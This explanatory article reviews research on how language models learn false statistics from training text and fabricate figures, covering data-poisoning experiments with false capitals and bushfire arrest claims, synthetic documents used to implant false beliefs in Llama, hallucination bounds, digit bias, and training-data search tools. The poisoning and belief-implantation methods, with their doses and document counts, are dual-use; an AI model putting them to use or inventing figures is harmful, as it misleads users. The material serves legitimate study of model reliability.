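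The results for the two smallest models fit the arithmetic of the loss fairly well. Their corpus kept 465 true sentences about each target country. At a dose of 500, the false sentences slightly outnumbered the true ones, and the models favoured the false capital in 54.5% of cases. At 1,000, the false sentences outnumbered the true ones by about two to one, and the models favoured the false capital every time. If a model picks the likelier of two answers, it can give the same answer every time even when only a majority of its training text supports it.

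Tian and Rizoiu mainly studied what happens when somebody uses a model's answers. They built a game with eight city cards, one showing the true capital of a country and another the false one. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital is among four of the cities, and a fixed rule picks the card that best matches the answers. At a dose of 1,000, the rule picked the false capital's card in only 2.7% to 21.3% of games for models with false training, which was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than for the matched models with true training.

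The game exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the rule can correct one wrong answer out of seven, and the false card usually needs at least three answers in its favour to beat the true one. But a gap remains without the game. On single questions that separated the two capitals, the smallest model leaned towards the false capital on 42.4% of boards, compared with 26.9% to 28.6% after true training and 100% on the direct test.

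The damage also extended beyond the false card. Accuracy in the game fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, because a mixture of true and false answers can point to a third city. At a dose of 500, countries that still passed the direct test accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the smallest model's choice went from the true capital to the false one. So a direct test of a fact may be a poor guide to how that fact affects a model's other work, in either direction.

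At a dose of 1,000, false sentences made up about 35% of the smallest models' training text, a far larger share than any one statistic could have of the text on the web.

### A false arrest count

Tian and Rizoiu also tested a real-world statistic at a much lower dose. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists, and some gave the number as 183. The police had reported taking legal action of some kind against 183 people, 24 of whom were charged with deliberately lighting fires. The posts had therefore misstated what the 183 counted before any model was trained on it.

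The two researchers trained a small Qwen model on text that included 100 passages from these posts, about 1.8% of the total, and then asked it for summaries, opinions and news briefs about the fires. In 15 of 36 answers, the model stated that police had arrested people for arson. It did so in 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts, and in 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Each result combines three training runs, which varied a lot. In the three runs with the false posts, the model made the claim in 5, 2 and 8 of 12 answers.

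Only seven of the 15 false accounts gave the number 183. Others said that police had arrested 13 or 133 people. The models trained on neutral text also often gave 133 when asked how many people were charged, so 133 probably did not come from the posts. A model can evidently inherit a claim and fabricate the figure in it, so the two kinds of error are less distinct than their definitions suggest. Searching the answers for "183" would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

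A second experiment varied the number and the wording separately. When the passages described arrests for arson, the model falsely claimed arrests in 58.3% of answers if the passages gave the true count of 24, and in 66.7% if they gave 183. When the passages gave 183 but correctly described charges, the model never claimed arrests, though it repeated the 183 in 41.7% of answers. These percentages are rough because each version had only twelve answers, but the model clearly learned the number and its meaning separately.

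As training continued, the models also became less likely to repeat the exact number but still produced large ones. Between an early and a late point in training on the original posts, replies giving 183 as the number of people charged fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48, mostly because 133 replaced it. No model produced 24 at the end. Tian and Rizoiu checked whether each reply would wrongly exceed a threshold of 50 or 100. Over the same period, the wrong outcomes rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96. Some of these errors came from a lack of knowledge, since neutral training also ended with 68 wrong outcomes out of 96.

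### What correction undoes

Further training without the false capitals did not remove them. In one set of runs, the number of answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true capitals worked much better on direct questions. In the game, its effect depended on how the model had learned the falsehoods.

| How the false sentences entered | Preference for the true capital after correction | Game accuracy after correction |
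|---|---|---|
| In place of the true sentences | 96.4% to 100% | 10.8% |
| Alongside the true sentences | 98.8% | 82.7% |

Picking a card at random would succeed 12.5% of the time. In the first case, models given the same correction without earlier false training scored 88.4%, so the false training caused the harm. On 696 of 825 boards, the falsely trained model favoured the true capital in all five wordings but still led to the wrong card, which was rarely the false capital's. Its yes-or-no answers had become almost uninformative. In the second case, some of the comparison models without false training also got worse, and neither group was consistently worse than the other. Each case used only three runs of one small model. When Tian and Rizoiu tried the correction on larger Llama and Gemma models, it restored the facts but also damaged the game performance of models that had never seen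 a falsehood, so the loss could not be attributed to the false training.

The second case is closer to the web, where true and false statements appear together. But a sourceless statistic such as the 80% biodiversity figure often has no true counterpart, and the experiments did not include corrections stating only that the answer is unknown.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Daniel Alexander Alber and colleagues also compared models trained on misinformation with models that were not. According to Tian and Rizoiu, they went beyond questions about the altered facts and had reviewers judge the clinical harm in passages the models wrote. The reviewers did not know which model had written each passage. This test is more realistic than a choice between two cities, because people who ask about health mostly read explanations.

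### How deep a planted claim goes

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that repeats a planted claim drops it as soon as somebody objects. For each of 24 false claims, a language model wrote about 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, as if the claim were true. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B, a fairly large open model, on these documents and an equal amount of ordinary web text. One claim was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Another included a false vote margin of 52% to 48%.

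The trained models used the claims in tasks that never mentioned them. When Slocum and colleagues asked for a smart oven's software or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, the answers tended to reflect the higher temperature. The models mostly stood by the claims when told that their training had included something false, and through four rounds of argument with another model. More reasoning time made little difference, and models switched between accepting and rejecting a claim in their written reasoning in at most about 10% of cases.

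Training implanted false but conceivable events much more firmly than claims that contradicted basic science, such as a false law of gravity. The probability that the original model gave to a false claim predicted fairly well how firmly training would implant it. Sourceless statistics usually sound plausible and seldom contradict anything else a model has learned, so training probably implants them firmly too. This is an inference, because Slocum and colleagues grouped their claims by plausibility, not by whether they contained a number.

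The claims typically began to take hold at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Fernández-Llamazares and colleagues found the biodiversity claim in only 348, but the two numbers are hard to compare. The 348 are only the documents the researchers found, and a model that learns a sourceless statistic may have no competing figure to replace, whereas the cake recipe had to replace one. The experiments also trained a finished model on the documents instead of scattering them through pretraining.

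Training on paraphrases of a single text was enough to change the models' answers to direct questions, but the models used a claim more widely when it appeared in many kinds of document, as the biodiversity figure would. The planted claims were at least as firmly fixed in larger models as in smaller ones, so there is little reason to expect that scale alone will solve the problem.

Models seem to accept a claim less firmly when it appears only in their prompt than when they have trained on it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept facts supplied in their prompts. These models accepted such facts more readily than a model without this training, but when repeatedly challenged, they abandoned them more easily than models that had trained on 10,000 documents about the fact.

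### Whether models discount unreliable sources

A careful reader gives less weight to a source that has been wrong before. The training loss does not require a model to do this, but training might produce the behaviour anyway, because recognising reliable text helps a model predict other text. Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) found a small effect of this kind in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*.

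Researchers gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a model on definitions saying who each alias stood for, along with questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two random strings, representing two sources. Definitions with the first string always agreed with the questions and answers, and those with the second never did. The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions and answers to confirm or contradict them. The model absorbed the new definitions from the reliable source better than those from the unreliable one.

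The gap shrank as the strings became worse guides to reliability, and disappeared when they carried no information. When a string was right 95% of the time, the model relied more on the string than on whether a particular definition agreed with the other text. A model could therefore accept occasional errors from a source with a good record. The effect became noticeable in models with about a billion weights and grew with model size. On a more direct test, however, the model absorbed definitions from a third, unfamiliar source better than those from the reliable one, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain why. They stress that they used only toy data.

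Slocum and colleagues tested whether models discount claims based on their source in more natural text, and found almost no such effect. They rewrote their false documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all, and models learned the planted claims about equally well. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the claims somewhat on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. This result and Krasheninnikov and colleagues' can both be right, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model was trained on text that repeatedly contradicted one source, while Slocum and colleagues' documents all agreed with one another.

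Small models can also learn to treat one false statement as a sign that the next will be false. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), researchers trained small models on pairs of statements that were either both true or both false. The models came to represent true and false text differently, and after a false statement they gave less probability to the true completion they had memorised.

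Neither mechanism seems likely to catch a typical sourceless statistic, because both require a sign of unreliability, either a source that other texts contradict or false statements nearby. The biodiversity figure appeared in World Bank and UN reports whose other contents are mostly accurate, so a model that had learned to treat such reports as reliable would, if anything, learn the figure more readily. None of these studies tested statistics, or compared a figure surrounded by accurate statements with the same figure surrounded by false ones.

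Models show clearer source preferences when they read conflicting documents in a prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that 13 open models preferred information from institutions such as governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source could reverse the preference. This result is about prompts rather than training, but it gives little reason to expect that models learn from the number of sources instead of the number of copies.

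### Text that quotes a figure to debunk it

An article that debunks a statistic has to state it, usually several times. Training on the article teaches the model to predict "80%" near words such as "Indigenous" and "biodiversity", but also to predict words such as "baseless" near the figure and those words. The loss alone doesn't determine which association carries over to a plain question, so the article could make the model more or less likely to repeat the figure.

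In the most relevant experiment, Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every false training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, the notice also listed the false parts. These warnings weakened the models' belief in only the most outlandish claims and had little or no effect on the plausible ones. The models could recognise the documents as untrustworthy when asked, but this did not stop them from learning the plausible claims during training.

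Apart from the notice at the top, these documents asserted the claim throughout, whereas a real fact-check argues against its claim from start to finish. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a footnote or warning label than about a whole article such as the *Nature* comment. It does suggest that a caveat at the top of a report will not stop a model from learning the number below it.

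Other results suggest that models handle denials poorly in general. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that models answered only about half of negated prompts correctly, and its researchers suspect that models lean towards the affirmative answer. In one open model, accuracy on these prompts fell early in pretraining before recovering. In a footnote, Krasheninnikov and colleagues mention replacing their two random strings with "is" and "is not". The model then absorbed the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when asked directly who an alias stood for, but not when asked about that person's life.

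None of these experiments trained a model on fact-checks of a statistic, so it is unclear whether such articles make a model less or more likely to repeat a false figure. The number of fact-checks may matter as much as their effect, since even very effective debunking of the biodiversity claim would have had to outweigh hundreds of repetitions.

A fact-check that supplies a measured figure would probably correct a model better than one that only rejects the false figure. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, leaving the false capitals out of later training did little, while stating the true ones restored correct answers to direct questions. Correction worked less well for numbers in the bushfire results: training on the corrected posts nearly eliminated the false claims about arrests, but half of the answers still gave the wrong number of people charged, often 14 instead of 24.

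## How a model produces a figure that nobody wrote

Cleaner training text would give a model fewer unsourced figures to repeat, but it would not stop the model from making up its own. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, who led the work, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong and none in the right season. They also asked three models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007, while the real one is from 2001. The web may well contain a wrong date or two for Kalai, but it is unlikely to contain all of these.

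Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, trace such inventions to the difference between predicting text and stating facts. One of their examples is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful because people often write that. A program that writes whole sentences on the same principle will choose a plausible combination of person, dish, restaurant and day, and nearly every such sentence will be false. Pretraining rewards good prediction, so it produces such a program even if every sentence in the training text is true.

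How often should the model invent something? An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing gives the answer. Suppose a text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. Take out one mention at random. The chance that the rest of the text doesn't contain that birthday is 200 in 1,000, or 20%. The next birthday to turn up in new text is in much the same position as the one taken out, so the chance that it is new is also about 20%. This 20% is the singleton rate. (It is a share of mentions, not of people, so it makes no difference whether the other 800 mentions are of a dozen celebrities or of hundreds of minor officials.)

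A good predictor has to assign about a fifth of its probability to those new birthdays, although it has no way to determine which dates are right. When the same model writes text, about a fifth of the birthdays it gives are absent from its training data, and all but about one in 365 of those are wrong.

Kalai and Vempala turn this into a lower bound. For n training documents, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

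hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Miscalibration here is the gap between the probabilities the model assigns to statements and how often those statements occur, after grouping the statements it considers equally likely. The last two terms are small when the training text is large and false statements vastly outnumber true ones.

### Writing true statements and recognising them

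Kalai and colleagues later derived the bound from a more general result that links writing true statements to the simpler task of recognising them. The general result also covers questions and "I don't know" answers.

Let V be the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible false ones. Someone puts together a test, half of it drawn from real text, which is all valid by assumption, and half drawn evenly from the E falsehoods. Any language model can act as the judge. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, and otherwise rejects it. The judge can make two kinds of mistake, and both cause false statements when the model writes:

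- It accepts a fraction a of the falsehoods. That makes a × E statements, each with a probability above 1/E, so the model writes one of them at least a fraction a of the time.
- It rejects valid statements that make up a fraction r of real text. If the model is calibrated, the statements it rejects also make up a fraction r of what it writes. At most V of them are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/E, so valid statements account for no more than V/E. Falsehoods must fill the rest, which is at least r − V/E.

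Half of the test is valid and half is false, so the judge's error rate is (a + r)/2. Adding the two kinds of false statement gives:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

The δ measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of real text those statements make up.

A judge can learn to spot a spelling mistake, because spelling follows patterns. Nothing in the training text helps it judge a birthday that the text never mentions. For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues arrive at a bound in terms of the singleton rate s, the number N of training examples and the number E of wrong answers to each question:

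error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The full bound is slightly lower because it subtracts two small terms. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so with 100 million training examples and perfect calibration the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%. With one million examples it is about 8%, and with 10,000 there is no guaranteed minimum. The bound is therefore close to 20% only for very large training sets. They also prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate no higher than about the singleton rate, which is 20% here.

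For a whole-number percentage, which has 100 wrong values, the second term subtracts two percentage points instead of about half a point. The singleton rate of statistics matters much more. None of this work measures that rate, but it could well be high. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows, and that the web has many unremarkable records, such as notes of public meetings, whose contents nobody repeats.

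### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors. This favours the model, since false text can only add to its mistakes, but it also affects what counts as a mistake. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, explain that the definition counts as a fact anything that the source of the training text might state, so for a model trained on Wikipedia, whatever Wikipedia states is a fact. A model that learned the wrong release year for the Casio watch from Wikipedia would be making no error by this definition. The bound therefore covers only fabricated figures, and inherited ones add to the total.

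The facts must also follow no pattern, and statistics only partly meet this condition. A model whose training data lacks a certain town's unemployment rate can still assign 6% a higher probability than 60%, but it has much less basis for choosing between 6.1% and 6.4%. A fabricated statistic should therefore usually be of a believable size, with exact digits that are little more than a guess, and the believable size makes the fabrication harder for a reader to notice.

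The bound does not apply when a rule determines the answer, and a wrong number then has other causes. For example, when asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

Finally, the model must be calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining should make δ small. If a model gave too much or too little probability to the statements it accepts, scaling that probability would lower its loss, which is what pretraining minimizes. The argument does not extend to assistants, because post-training optimizes for other goals. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found it well calibrated after pretraining and less so after post-training. An assistant can in principle avoid fabrication by looking up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replying "I don't know",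 but the usual ways of grading models reward a guess over that reply.

However, making a model badly calibrated does not by itself stop it from hallucinating. Das and Srivastava show that hallucination depends on what they call innovation, the probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training text. A model with some innovation will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, while one with none can only repeat its training text. One of Kalai and Vempala's original bounds weakened as the training text grew, which left open the possibility that enough data would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava's version of the bound does not weaken in this way, so more data alone will not help a model that still has some innovation.

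Their proof treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, so it does not cover a model that correctly calculates a new figure from figures it has seen, for instance by adding the populations of several towns.

### Why repetition cuts both ways

Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to invent facts that appear more than once in its training text. Invented references are therefore somewhat puzzling, because the title of a published paper usually appears in several places, such as other papers' reference lists and the researchers' own websites. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store all these titles. The singleton rate is a lower bound on the error rate, and other weaknesses can push errors above it.

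In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared. They began with very simple models that choose each word or name based only on the one before it, and trained them on 10,000 film records, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records the models generated rose from about 0% to about 50%. This smaller increase is consistent with the theory, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

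They then trained four small language models on synthetic biographies. Repeating 5% of the biographies ten times during the last third of training reduced false statements by roughly 40% in one model, T5-Small, and this is the headline figure. The same late repetition made two GPT-2 models worse, and those models are closer in design to today's assistants. Repetition early in training reduced their false statements by only 8% to 10%. Combining early and late repetition helped none of the four models.

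Miao and Kearns think repetition works by making the model overconfident about the repeated facts. The model then writes more of what it has learned well and fewer of the statements it is unsure about, where true and false ones look alike. Miao and Kearns warn that the model may also bring up the repeated facts too often.

Repetition in the training data makes a model less likely to invent a figure because it gives the model one to repeat, and this works just as well when the repeated figure is false. With statistics, that could do real harm. The $48 billion figure for identity theft appears more than once in the training data, so a model has no statistical reason to replace it with one of its own.

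Removing duplicates reduces the influence of widely copied claims, but it can also turn a fact that appeared two or three times into one that appears once. Miao and Kearns argue that developers should not remove duplicates by default. But their experiments repeated randomly chosen records from a collection in which every record counted as true. Doing the same with web text would repeat sourceless statistics along with sound ones, so a developer would first have to select text whose figures trace back to a measurement.

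### Which digits come out

The singleton rate concerns how often a model invents a figure and leaves open which figure it writes. One influence is the frequency of the digits themselves. In many collections of real-world numbers, small first digits are much more common than large ones. Benford's law gives the share of numbers that begin with the digit d:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Benford's law predicts that, in many datasets, 30.1% of numbers begin with 1 and 4.6% with 9. *Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) found that digit frequencies in a 22.4-terabyte collection of training text for open models closely matched the law.

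Shao and colleagues gave six open models arithmetic problems of seven kinds, chosen so that all ten digits appeared equally often in the correct answers. The models still wrote too many small digits. In Mistral 7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits instead of 10%, and 8 and 9 were rare. The skew was much stronger in the first incorrect digit of each of Mistral's wrong answers, where the frequencies came close to Benford's law. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B had to double the last number in a sequence ending in 2.95, 1.81 and 8.26, but it picked 1.81 as the last number. It picked correctly when a similar sequence ended in 1.05.

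To find where the preference arises, the researchers checked which digit a model favoured after each layer, or stage, of its computation. The preference for small digits emerged mainly in the last few layers. There it followed the output of the feed-forward neurons, which process each position in the text separately, much more closely than that of the attention mechanism, which carries information between positions. Added up over the whole model, the neurons' preferences for the digits correlated strongly (0.949) with how common the digits were in the training text, although this figure is based on only ten digits.

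To test whether these neurons affect which digits a model writes, Shao and colleagues switched off the 0.01% of them that most strongly favoured the digit 1, only while the model was writing digits. The number of 1s fell in all four models they tried. The largest drop was in Mistral's answers to questions about roots, where 1s fell from 21.6% of digits to 10.7%. Depending on the model and task, between 0.2% and 5.1% of all answers went from wrong to right.

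However, accuracy changed by only −1.4 to +1.3 percentage points, because the intervention also made some correct answers wrong. On root questions, for example, it corrected 5.0% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers, but the model's accuracy fell by 0.8 points, so about 5.8% of its answers must have gone from right to wrong. Shao and colleagues take the corrections as evidence that digit bias causes some errors. Most of the corrected answers had originally contained a wrong small digit, which supports their reading, but almost any disturbance to a model will turn a few wrong answers into right ones. Shao and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the training text causes the bias, which would require training models on text with different digit frequencies.

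The same preference may not be a flaw when a model fabricates a statistic. The arithmetic problems had evenly spread digits by design, but many real quantities follow Benford's law, in which 1 is a more common first digit than 9, so a model guessing such a quantity should start with a 1 more often. Accountants look for fraud by checking for departures from the law, and a model that has absorbed it could invent figures that pass this check. The experiments covered only arithmetic and models with 7 to 9 billion weights, so they explain at most a small part of how a model produces a figure like 27%.

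### Figures that belong to a kind of document

A model also learns what kinds of numbers a document usually contains. Summaries of company reports give revenue, growth and cash flow, and a model may learn to include these figures even when the report it is summarizing does not.

Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, produced this behaviour in a version of Mistral 7B that already followed instructions. They fine-tuned one copy, training it further on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing. They trained a second copy on the same examples plus 500 questions and answers about finance and 2,000 calculations. The original and the two copies then summarised 240 passages, 160 of them synthetic and 80 from the annual reports that American companies file. Half of the passages contained no absolute amounts, such as sums of money, though some had percentages.

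Software compared each summary with its passage and flagged three kinds of unsupported content. The percentages are shares of summaries:

| Model | Sums of money | Other large amounts | Percentages and trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.4% | 3.3% | 17.9% |
| Financial writing | 82.5% | 34.6% | 3.8% |
| Writing, questions and calculations | 90.8% | 45.8% | 13.3% |

Some passages contained no absolute amounts, so any sum of money in a summary had to be invented. On these passages, the software flagged 0.8% of the original model's summaries and 96.7% and 90.0% of those from the two fine-tuned models. One passage said that Nvidia's data-centre revenue had grown by 142%. The original model repeated that figure, but the model trained on financial writing instead reported that the company had revenue of $1.3 billion, growth of 13% and an operating cash flow of $1,038 million.

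The models often repeated the same invented amounts. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the summaries from the model trained on writing alone, and "USD 1011 million" in half of those from the other fine-tuned model. Li and Liu call these memorised values but did not trace them to particular training examples. If the amounts did come from the training data, the models copied the digits and invented only their connection to the company in the passage.

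The singleton rate does not explain this result, because the model was given the passage and could have left out any amount that did not appear in it. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must invent facts about a text it has been given. Here the fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to imitate the form of a financial summary at the expense of reporting what the passage says.

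A separate copy trained only on calculations learned some arithmetic, coming within 1% of the right answer on 32% of 50 test problems, compared with none for the original. Yet adding the calculations, together with the questions and answers, went along with more invented sums. To check whether the larger amount of training was the cause, Li and Liu trained another copy on 3,500 writing examples. Its rate was lower, at 64.6%, but it tended to repeat one sentence until it ran out of space, which left less room for inventions, so the comparison probably exaggerates the harm done by the added material. It also can't separate the effect of the calculations from that of the finance questions.

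The original model did worst in the last column, which covers claims such as "debt remained stable" as well as unsupported percentages. Li and Liu blame the software, which they think flagged faithful paraphrases. This does not quite fit their method, because the software was supposed to clear any claim whose key word appeared in the passage. But it would still have flagged a paraphrase that used a different word, such as "increased" for "was up", so they may be right for a slightly different reason. A check by two human readers gives them some support, since eight of the nine claims that the software wrongly flagged in this category came from the original model. But the software also missed nearly half of the unsupported claims that both readers found in this category.

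It was much better at detecting sums of money, missing only about 1% of the cases that the readers agreed on. Even so, some of the reported numbers for sums of money are inconsistent. The abstract gives 98% for the second fine-tuned model where the results give 90.8%, and the original model's 15 flagged summaries out of 240 are 6.3%, not 5.4%. Fourteen of those 15 came from real reports that contained figures, and Li and Liu say the model had copied these sums correctly. The main contrast is still enormous, but it comes from one small model doing one task after brief training on mostly synthetic text. It therefore shows how easily a model can pick up the habit, but is weak evidence of how many financial models have it.

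### Familiar subjects, unknown figures

When an assistant answers from its weights, it also has to determine whether to answer at all. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic, by tracing how the model's features switch one another on and off. Features are internal patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable things, such as a familiar name.

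Anthropic scientists found that the model declines to answer by default. A circuit produces a "can't answer" reply unless features that respond to familiar people and things suppress it. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, this mechanism can misfire when the model recognises a name but lacks the particular fact, because recognising the name suppresses the refusal anyway. This could explain why a model may confidently give false information about a celebrity but decline to answer questions about somebody obscure.

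The researchers also tested the circuit by interfering with it. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* reports that Claude declined to answer when they asked about Michael Batkin, a person they had invented. When they artificially activated the signals for familiarity, Claude began to make things up about him. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the question stayed the same and only the signal changed.

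Nobody designed this circuit; as Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains, models develop their own strategies during training, and developers then have to discover them. Ferrando and colleagues, in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025), found similar signals for whether a model recognises an entity such as an athlete or a film. By strengthening different signals, they could make a model refuse questions about entities it recognised or invent details about ones it didn't. The signals they found in a pretrained model also controlled refusals in the chat version, so post-training had apparently reused an existing mechanism for recognising entities.

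Many questions about statistics combine a familiar subject with a figure that the model has never seen, or that nobody has measured. For example, "What share of the world's biodiversity is on Indigenous land?" contains no unfamiliar term. If recognising the subject is enough to suppress a refusal, the model will answer, and the answer has to contain a number. Kalai and Vempala note in passing that training text hardly ever contains a sentence that breaks off with "actually never mind, I have no idea". A model that has begun to write that poetry improves memory by a certain percentage has therefore seen few examples of stopping to admit ignorance.

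The singleton rate concerns rare facts, the familiarity circuit concerns well-known names, and both can apply to the same question. Text about identity theft is plentiful, but a particular survey result about it may appear only once, so the subject is familiar while the figure is close to unknown. Hu and colleagues' model of competing associations also suggests that a well-known subject can make errors more likely, because a language model may rely on what the question contains when pretraining has left no strong association.

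The published examples involve people, athletes and films, so extending them to statistics is an inference. Researchers could easily test this by asking models for figures that nobody has measured, half about famous subjects and half about obscure ones. If familiarity with a subject stops models from refusing, they should invent more figures for the famous subjects, even though their training data contains far more about those subjects.

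## How to tell an inherited figure from a fabricated one

A false figure reads the same whether a model copied it from web pages or made it up, so finding out where the figure came from requires comparing the answer with the training text. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) did this for several kinds of false statement.

"HALoGEN: Fantastic LLM Hallucinations and Where to Find Them" tested 14 models on 10,923 prompts and collected about 150,000 answers. The prompts covered nine tasks, such as writing code, summarising news stories and finding references for a claim. Software split each answer into small claims and checked them against a source that suited the task. For code, it checked whether each imported package was listed in the official index of Python packages. GPT-4, one of the best of the 14, got between 4% and 86% of its claims wrong, depending on the task.

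The researchers then sorted errors by what the training text contained:

- In a Type A error, the correct fact was there, but the model still got it wrong.
- In a Type B error, the text contained the false claim, or a true one that becomes false out of context.
- In a Type C error, the text contained neither the correct fact nor the false one.

Type B covers inherited figures and some altered ones, and Type C is the clearest case of fabrication. Type A describes what the model could have learned, not where its wrong answer came from. The types can also overlap. For example, the web contains both the fact that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and the false claim that he was born in Kenya. Some sourceless statistics, such as the 80% biodiversity figure, can't be Type A errors because there is no correct figure that a training text could contain.

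The results varied by task. For software packages, between 38% and 72% of the names that models invented appeared in the corpus. The researchers read the matching documents for five packages per model and found that many of the names made sense there. Some belonged to a file in someone's own project, a function inside another package, or a program in a different language. A model can make the same mistake with a statistic if a document reports that 27% of participants dropped out of a study and the model repeats 27% as the study's result.

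The models often named the wrong college for US senators even though the right one was in the corpus. The researchers also asked about meetings that could not have happened, such as one between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. They examined 100 false accounts from each of three models and found that the two names rarely appeared in the same document, so the models had probably made up the meetings.

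These shares are hard to compare because the test for a Type B error changed from task to task. A package name counted if it appeared anywhere in the training data, while a senator's wrong college counted only if a sample of documents supported it. Under the package test, almost every invented percentage would count as present in the training data, because almost every percentage appears somewhere on the web.

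Summaries differ because the model is given the source text. Of 100 false statements in summaries by the better models, 83 came from misreading that text and 17 added information from outside it.

Ravichander and colleagues did not include statistics as a category. In the closest task, models had to count things, such as the planets whose names start with M. The models tested are now old, with the newest from the Llama 3 and GPT-4 generation, but newer models still make mistakes about facts they can state correctly. In tests by Hu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 could answer both relevant factual questions correctly in 53% to 58% of the cases where it picked the wrong scientist.

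A more serious limitation is that only one of the eight models in the package search, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, had public training data. For the Llama and GPT models, the researchers searched public web collections that may resemble the real data. OLMo also had the lowest share of matching package names, 28 of 73.

### Searching the training text

Reading trillions of words for every query would take too long, so tools that search training text sort every position in the corpus alphabetically by the words that follow it. This puts all copies of a phrase next to one another, where the tools can find and count them quickly. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a compressed version of this method for exact searches of internet-scale text.

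Exact search works well for a long, distinctive sentence but badly for a short figure. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) split a question about the *Communist Manifesto*, published on February 21, 1848, into short pieces and counted each piece in a corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens. "Manifesto" appeared about 1.6 million times and "on Feb 21" about 29,000 times, mostly, no doubt, in texts about other years and events. A search for "27%" would probably return millions of unrelated passages about discounts, election results or humidity.

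Zhang and colleagues also tested whether such counts could identify false answers. When models answered from memory, very common answers were often false. The frequency of the question's wording predicted whether an answer was right only slightly better than chance, and the probability the model assigned to its own answer predicted this better. Combining the two improved predictions slightly on most of the question sets.

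A better search looks for the whole claim, in more than one wording. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds and allows for replaced, added and missing words. A search for "poetry improves memory by 27%" might also find "poems improve recall by 27%". The tool measures similarity by how people use words, so "gold medal" and "bronze medals" count as fairly close. It may also treat 27 and 35 as similar, which could help someone looking for an altered figure, but they would have to check the digits in every result. It also keeps word order, so it can miss a sentence that makes the same claim in a different order.

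Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, start from a model's answer, so the user does not have to think of a query. Their system covers the full training data of three OLMo models, about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens for the largest, including the post-training data. It works as follows:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
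2. It keeps about one stretch for every 20 tokens of the answer, favouring long stretches with rare words.
3. It fetches up to ten passages for each stretch and ranks the documents by how many words they share with the question and the answer, giving rare words more weight.

Tracing a typical answer to its training documents takes about 4.5 seconds. In one example, OLMo's output includes the claim that Seattle's Space Needle dates from the 1962 World's Fair, and the user can open a training document with the same words and see which website it came from. This should work well for a statistic that people copy word for word, such as "80% of the world's biodiversity".

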